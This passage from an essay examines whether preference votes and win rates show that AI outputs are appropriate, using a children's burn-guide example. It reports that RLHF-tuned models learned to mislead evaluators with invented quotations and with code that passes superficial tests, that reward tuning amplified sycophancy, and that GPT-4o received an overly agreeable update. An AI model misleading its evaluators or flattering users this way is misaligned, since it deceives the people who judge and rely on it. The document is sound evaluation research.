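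In the second experiment, a shop assistant lies to a customer who is buying something mainly to earn reward points. People thought a lie about the points mattered more to him than a lie about what the product was, yet they also thought he had consented more fully when the lie was about the points. Seven of eight models reproduced each of these judgments. In the third experiment, all eight models matched people's ranking of a hidden fee as likely to be enforceable, less clearly agreed to, and least of all fair.

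Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying what matters to people than how much it matters. The original studies were already public, and Arbel acknowledges that some may have leaked into the training data. A developer could still use simulated parents to find out which details of a burn guide are worth testing, but the share of simulated parents who accept the guide would be a poor estimate of the share of real parents who would accept it.

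Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, compared models and people on 25 questions, including Tobia's 13 legal ones. They put each question to 26 models, 20 times per model. They also surveyed 500 people, about half of whom estimated reasonable amounts while the rest estimated ideal ones. Some of the medians for reasonable amounts were far apart:

| | People | Models |
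|---|---|---|
| Weeks a defendant waits for a criminal trial | 6 | 12 |
| Days the government can detain an immigrant before removal | 10 | 90 |
| Percentage of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15 | 5 |
| Months an employer can stop a former employee working for a competitor | 6 | 12 |

Patel and colleagues suggest that the models lean towards governments and companies. They also say that the models match people fairly well overall and that no median is wildly different, which is hard to reconcile with a difference between 10 days and 90 days.

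The models may simply have been recalling rules. Ninety days is also the period US law sets for removing someone after a final order. On the landlord question, almost all the models answered 24 hours, while people's answers varied much more. Patel and colleagues similarly observe that models sometimes treat a flexible standard as a fixed rule.

The models' answers were also closer to those of men, white people, people aged 45 or over and graduates than to those of other respondents. These differences were consistent but small. For example, on a measure where 1 means an identical pattern of answers, the models averaged 0.706 with graduates and 0.687 with people with less education. All 26 models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

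### Whose idea of a sensible person?

Mayo Moran, a legal scholar whom Arbel quotes, observes that the reasonable person often bears "a rather suspicious similarity to the judge". Raters may also model the sensible person on themselves. Arbel cites research in which people judging someone else's harmful action relied more on what they would have done themselves than on the standard of a reasonably prudent person.

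A shared standard can be unjust as well. Tobia points out that if common beliefs determine what is reasonable, common racist beliefs may count as reasonable too. Rane notes that a century or two ago, people would have called it unreasonable for a woman to be a lawyer. Rane also gives the example of an AI system built in an American laboratory that watches for poachers in African national parks. It could easily mistake a farmer protecting livestock for a poacher, because its developers never learned what is normal there.

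The best reply to these objections is that people can argue about what is reasonable in a way they usually can't about taste. The farmer can explain the gun, and a sensible outsider should then change their mind. But this works only if someone asks the farmer, and some disagreements will remain even after everyone has given their reasons. For example, medical evidence can settle whether to put ice on a burn, but not fully whether a ten-year-old should treat one without an adult.

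### A rating form for the burn guide

A parent either lets a child use a guide or doesn't, so reasonableness involves a threshold. Comparing guides ranks them without showing whether any of them meets that threshold, so raters have to judge each guide by itself. They also need a description of the situation, because "fetch an adult" is good advice only if an adult is nearby. They should give reasons so that someone can check whether their objections are sound.

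A form might look like this:

| Part of the form | What the rater reads |
|---|---|
| Situation | A parent has asked for an illustrated guide that a ten-year-old can follow to treat a small burn at home. There is a tap in the room and an adult in the house. |
| Reference | A page on small burns from a current first-aid manual |
| Decision | Would a sensible parent let the child follow this guide exactly as it is? Yes / No / I don't know |
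| Reason | Which sentence or picture most affected your answer, and why? |
| Repair | If you answered no, what is the smallest change that would make the guide acceptable? |
| Plausibility | Does any picture show something that couldn't exist or happen, apart from fantasy that the parent requested? If so, could it mislead the child? |
| Basis | Did you rely on first-aid training, your own experience, the manual page or a guess? |

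Raters give their decision in words because a number can seem more precise than it is. Rane describes a Nevada trial in which the judge told the jury that "beyond a reasonable doubt" was about seven and a half on a scale of ten. The state's supreme court reversed the trial court's decision and called the concept "inherently qualitative". Similarly, a rating of 7 out of 10 for a burn guide doesn't show whether a child should use the guide.

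The form also leaves out what happened to any child who used the guide. Tobia and colleagues cite a study of mock jurors who judged therapists' decisions about potentially dangerous patients. When told that the patient had later become violent, 24% found the therapist negligent, compared with 9% when not told the outcome. Raters who hear that a child got worse may also judge the same advice more harshly.

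The manual page matters more than the phrase "a sensible parent" because it gives parents who have always used ice a reason to reconsider. The phrase may do little to stop raters from imagining what they would do themselves. The choice of raters also matters. When the researcher behind the original negligence experiment ran it with a small class of law and economics students, almost all of them applied the economic test that ordinary people had largely ignored.

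With a preference question, the rater would see two guides and answer only "Which do you prefer?" The two methods could give these results:

| Pair of guides | Likely preference | Likely answers on the form |
|---|---|---|
| A has charming pictures and recommends ice; B has plain pictures and recommends water | A, if raters don't know about ice | No for A, yes for B |
| Two guides that both recommend ice | The prettier one | No for both |
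| Two guides that both recommend water | The prettier one | Yes for both, if nothing else is wrong |

The form is slower, and a developer can't use it to learn which of two acceptable guides people would enjoy more. The developer also still has to interpret the answers. If 18 parents accept a guide and two nurses reject it because its third picture shows ice, the developer should look at the picture before counting votes. If the raters instead split over whether a child should treat a burn alone, the developer may be able to use their answers about repairs to find a version both sides would accept, such as one that first tells the child to call an adult.

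## From winning comparisons to being appropriate or reasonable: testing the inference

Developers usually report win rates rather than answers to a form like the one for the burn guide. Whether we can infer from a win rate that outputs are appropriate or reasonable is a question of validity.

### Validity as an argument from score to claim

No instrument measures appropriateness directly. In 1955, the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that anyone who interprets a test score as a measure of an abstract quality has to justify that interpretation. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) applies this idea to AI and concludes that many benchmarks lack the evidence to justify such interpretations.

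Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, borrow a method from social scientists, who have long had to measure contested concepts such as democracy. It has four levels:

| Level | Burn guide example |
|---|---|
| Background concept: everything people might mean | "Appropriate for a child" |
| Systematised concept: an explicit definition | Contains nothing that families or staff at this school would object to |
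| Measurement instrument | The questions, the raters and the rule for combining answers |
| Measurements | 92% of guides drew no objection |

A developer who only asks "Which guide do you prefer?" skips defining what to measure. Wallach and colleagues point out that a written definition lets people without technical training, such as parents, argue about that choice.

They also list seven kinds of evidence for validity. A measure should look sensible and cover the whole concept. It should agree with other good measures of the same quality, and it shouldn't simply track a different quality. If appropriateness scores rise whenever the pictures get prettier, they may be measuring prettiness. The measure should also predict relevant outcomes, fit what researchers already know, and cause no harm when people use it.

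No single check is enough to support this inference. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) treats validity as an argument built from several kinds of evidence, and *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) takes a similar approach to AI exam marking, based on the professional standards for educational tests. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that using the same procedure for both systems doesn't make a comparison valid. For example, voters may judge two generators in exactly the same way but compare how appealing the outputs are, not how appropriate or reasonable.

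The inference to test is "People prefer this model's outputs to the baseline's, so its outputs are appropriate and reasonable." It needs six premises:

1. The raters judged appropriateness and reasonableness.
2. They could detect when an output fell short.
3. The raters and prompts represent actual use.
4. An output that beats the baseline's is good enough.
5. Combining the votes doesn't hide serious objections.
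6. The link between votes and quality survives tuning on the same kind of votes.

If one of these is false, the outputs may still be appropriate and reasonable, but the win rate gives us much less reason to think so.

### Did raters judge the right quality?

Most preference questions don't mention appropriateness or reasonableness. The best argument for still inferring these qualities from winning comparisons is that people take them into account anyway. A parent who finds a picture frightening, for example, will probably vote against it without being asked whether it is appropriate.

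Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how much different kinds of error affect people's overall ratings of a text. They used 900 texts, most of them written by language models. One group of crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, while another group marked ten kinds of error. Six kinds lowered the overall rating. Refusing the request lowered it most, and factual errors had much less effect. The other four kinds were too rare for the study to show whether raters cared about them.

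Style can also decide the overall choice when accuracy is about equal. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants agreed about equally often with a human's and an AI's comments on individual sentences, but 43.9% preferred the AI's comments overall and 23.4% preferred the human's, apparently because of style and structure. The overall preference for the AI's comments is therefore not evidence that they were more accurate.

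### Could raters detect the problem?

Even a rater who wants to choose the correct answer may be unable to recognise it. Hosking and colleagues instructed language models to answer either cautiously or assertively, and compared crowdworkers' error reports with their own more careful checks of 300 examples for each kind of error. Crowdworkers missed factual errors overall, and missed more when the text was assertive. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings, at 0.68. The correlation doesn't show which caused which, and the researchers weren't neutral checkers, but the pattern fits the explanation that people trust a confident tone.

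Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether tuning makes errors harder to detect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means tuning a model on a reward learned from people's judgements. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators could consult the story and had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. In the other task, they had ten minutes to check a computer program.

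| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward from general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Story questions, reward made for the task | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Correctness hardly changed in any row. The tuned models had learned to invent supporting quotations and to write programs that passed the few simple tests people usually try.

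Part of this result probably comes from faults in the set-up. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions they checked were unanswerable. The reward model wasn't given the story. They reran the experiment with the general reward, giving both models the full text and using a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two experiments, although they found that the code had also truncated about a third of the programming problems.

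The criticism makes the original study weak evidence about ordinary tuning, where a model can often earn rewards by being right. But the faulty set-up resembles the burn guide test in one respect. Voters who don't know about ice and have no first-aid manual can't check the advice, just as that reward model couldn't check the story.

Later studies suggest that raters' choices can be weakly held and easy to sway. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between pairs of chatbot answers and then explain their choices. On some trials, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. They failed to report 91% of these swaps. One participant praised a rejected answer as "specific and accurate" although it called Lucifer a planet. The study doesn't directly measure how many errors people miss, and 40% showed some sign of awareness,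 so a few may have noticed a swap without reporting it. Still, a recorded preference may be less settled than it looks. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) also cites a finding that both people and model judges favour answers with fake references or rich formatting, regardless of correctness.

The best recent evidence concerns sycophancy, excessive agreement with or flattery of the user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either tended to take their side or didn't. Those with the agreeable chatbot became about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet people trusted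 the agreeable chatbot more, and an earlier version of the paper reports that they rated its answers 9% higher in quality. In another experiment, making the chatbot's tone warm or machine-like didn't change the effect on people's judgement, so agreement seems to matter more than friendliness.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) uses a puzzle with a known answer, which avoids the objection that nobody knows who was really right in those conflicts. People had to work out a rule about numbers, and sycophantic feedback made them less likely to find it and more confident in their guesses.

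The timing of feedback also matters. *RLHS* (2025) found that feedback given right after a consultation often misrepresented how useful the advice turned out to be. Similarly, a parent may rate a burn guide before having to use it.

Raters do badly when checking takes knowledge or effort, but they do well when an error is obvious. In Hosking and colleagues' study, they gave the lower rating to an answer meant for a different question more than 97% of the time.

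### What carries over to images

The experiments on assertiveness, persuasion and agreement used only text. The closest image evidence comes from Roy and colleagues, whose annotators usually chose the correct image over a more typical but wrong one, and agreed fairly well with one another (kappas of 0.65 to 0.71). So an attractive or familiar subject doesn't always distract people from a mistake.

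That test favoured the raters, though. Every mistake concerned something visible, such as the number of objects, a colour or a position, and the question was about matching the prompt. The six annotators were also researchers and master's graduates. Raters can count branches just by looking at a picture, but to spot the error in a lifelike picture of ice on a burn, they must already know that ice is harmful.

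Polished pictures could plausibly make errors in a guide harder to notice, as confident wording does in text. The high correlations between ratings of image quality and image–text match in InterMT are consistent with this. A direct test would be to show people the same incorrect advice with either plain or polished pictures and count how many in each group notice the error.

### Do the raters and prompts represent actual use?

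A public voting site attracts people who enjoy making pictures, and many of their requests have little to do with first aid. Wallach and colleagues stress that a measure valid in one context may not be valid in another, so votes on fantasy portraits are weak evidence about school handouts.

This premise is easier to repair than most, because a developer can recruit parents and use their real requests. Group differences may also be small, as they mostly were in the DIVE study of harmful images. But even a perfect sample of users can leave out other people affected by an output. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, only one side of each conflict rated the chatbot. An exploratory analysis in the earlier version found that the agreeable chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. Similarly, the burn guide a parent chooses would affect the child who has the burn.

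### Is a winning output good enough?

A win rate is only a relative measure, so a winner can still be unacceptable. On Wen and colleagues' story questions, for example, approval rose by 9.4 points with the general reward, while accuracy stayed around 50%, which is what a model would get by guessing between two answers.

Developers can reply that modern baselines are already good, so anything that beats them must be good too. This argument works only if someone has checked the baseline for the same quality that the raters compared, as with the guide that a nurse had approved.

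### Do serious objections survive the count?

Majority voting can erase a strong objection from a minority. Reward models can partly avoid this problem. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that if the Bradley–Terry model fits the votes, the average score gap between two kinds of answer depends on the average log-odds of the votes, so lopsided results count for more than narrow ones.

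Suppose guides with a joke beat guides without one by 60% to 40% on eleven prompts, but lose by 99% to 1% on a twelfth, where the joke is cruel. Each win contributes log(60/40), or 0.41, and the loss contributes log(1/99), or −4.60. The total is negative, so guides with a joke get a slightly lower average score, although they won 55% of all votes.

This helps only when nearly everyone objects. It doesn't help a minority, such as the parents offended by the cartoon of the crying child, because their votes don't show how strongly they feel.

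### Does the link survive tuning?

Tuning can exploit any gap between what raters reward and what the developer wants. Shapira and colleagues show how a modest bias can grow. Suppose a parent writes, "I'm going to put ice on the burn. Please make a guide," and the untuned model goes along with this 20% of the time. Raters who share the belief choose the agreeing guide in 73% of comparisons, which corresponds to a score gap of 1. With the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model, the best trade-off multiplies each guide's original probability by exp(reward/β):

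| Penalty weight β | Share of guides that recommend ice |
|---|---|
| Before tuning | 20% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 93% |

More generally, agreement increases exactly when the average of exp(reward/β) is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. Because of the exponential, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can be enough to increase agreement.

To see how often real reward models have this bias, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which a user states or hints at a false belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the team picked the highest-scoring of several answers, agreement rose on those prompts and fell on the others. Tuning strengthens whichever tendency the raters' votes favour,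 so it can also make a model more truthful where raters reward truth, which is the best reply to the objection.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since that person may share the prompt's mistake. They didn't test this. If true, it matters for collections like Pick-a-Pic and Arena, whose voters judge responses to their own prompts.

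The usual checks on a reward model may not reveal unreliable votes. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels in a set of chatbot preferences, a small reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Even when models were trained on completely random labels, their scores for the answers they picked rose as they chose from larger sets, although a model trained on the original labels showed no improvement in those answers.

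### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, shows several of these problems in a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model overly agreeable, and soon withdrew it. In its 29 April statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

According to a later account quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

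The tests before release didn't stop it. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test, where different users get different versions, seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on release tested specifically for sycophancy.

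ISPR's *Perils of presence* describes this as overriding the experts in favour of a larger group of ordinary users. That is partly fair, but the experts were more worried about tone and style and hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. The A/B test also used real users, so a more representative sample might not have helped. The evaluation lacked a question about the right quality, asked over a long enough period. The evidence is one company's account of its own mistake, and the company released several changes together, so the episode can't show how much of the problem the thumbs-up ratings caused.

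### Which repairs help

Expert raters help most with errors that ordinary people can't see. A nurse, for example, will notice the ice on a burn. But experts also need time and the right materials. Wen and colleagues' programming evaluators were students with relevant training who could earn bonuses for correct answers, but they misjudged nearly half of the tuned model's programs. Experts on burns also have no special authority on what families at a particular school find offensive.

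Asking a separate question about each quality makes the votes easier to interpret. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had seven people compare pairs of text answers. On 21 cases chosen because model judges disagreed about them, the people agreed 57.6% of the time about which answer was better overall but 92.8% of the time about specific attributes. Much of their disagreement may have been about how much each attribute matters. The set is small and selected, though, and high average agreement can hide low agreement on the most important attributes. When two model judges in the study chose different winners, they agreed 91.5% of the time about which answer was more harmful but only 64.2% of the time about which was more factually accurate.

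Asking separate questions doesn't guarantee separate judgements either. Hosking and colleagues told crowdworkers to judge facts independently of the request, but the crowdworkers still reported more factual errors in answers meant for a different question. A bad overall impression seems to have affected their other judgements. A developer can reduce this effect by having different people judge the advice and the pictures, and by showing the advice as plain text.

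An acceptability threshold can show whether a model's output is good enough, which comparisons alone can't, but each essential quality needs its own threshold. A guide that scores 5 out of 5 for charm and 1 for safety averages 3, which might pass a single threshold. The developer should also set the thresholds before seeing the results, or they will be tempted to put them just below the new model's scores.

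Reporting results by group can reveal objections that an average hides, but each group needs enough people. If 3 of 20 parents from one community object to a guide, the 95% confidence interval for that community's objection rate runs from about 5% to 36%. The developer should read the three parents' reasons before deciding whether the objection is common enough to matter.

Raters who played no part in training provide a useful check, but new criteria matter more because new raters may miss the same problems as the training raters. A nurse who checks the model's outputs against a first-aid manual, for example, brings new information. But if the developer keeps adjusting the model until the nurse approves, the nurse's check becomes part of the training and gradually loses its value as an independent test.

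Model judges are not a simple substitute. Wu told 15 of them, mostly from 2024 and 2025, that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake. But when Wu explicitly pressed judges to abandon a choice, the typical judge did so about 91% of the time. A developer could still use a judge to look for a specific error, such as ice, after checking its verdicts against a nurse's.

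### What survives for the burn guide

Suppose a developer tunes a model on public votes and then tests it on 1,000 new requests for burn guides. One new visitor to the voting site judges each pair of guides, and the tuned model beats the untuned one 70% of the time.

| Premise | Does it hold in this test? |
|---|---|
| Raters judged the right quality | No. The question was "Which guide do you prefer?" |
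| They could detect problems | Partly. They could see a frightening picture, but many didn't know about ice. |
| Raters and prompts represent actual use | Partly. The requests were about burns, but few voters were parents at the school. |
| Winning means good enough | No. Nobody had checked the untuned model's guides. |
| Serious objections survive the count | No. The site recorded only the winner. |
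| The link survives tuning | Unknown. The new voters could have missed the same errors as the old ones. |

The result does support the narrower claim that visitors like these, shown requests like these and asked which guide they prefer, will choose the tuned model's guide over the untuned model's about 70% of the time. With 1,000 independent votes, the margin of error is about three points. Tuning on earlier votes doesn't undermine this claim, because the new votes directly measure which guide visitors prefer.

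To say more, the developer needs other evidence. Nurses could check the treatment advice in a random sample of the tuned model's guides, and families and staff could say whether they object to anything in them. If the nurses check 200 guides and find no dangerous advice, the true rate is probably below about 1.5%. This result would be a much better reason than the 70% win rate to let a child follow one of the guides, although up to about 15 in every thousand guides could still be dangerous.
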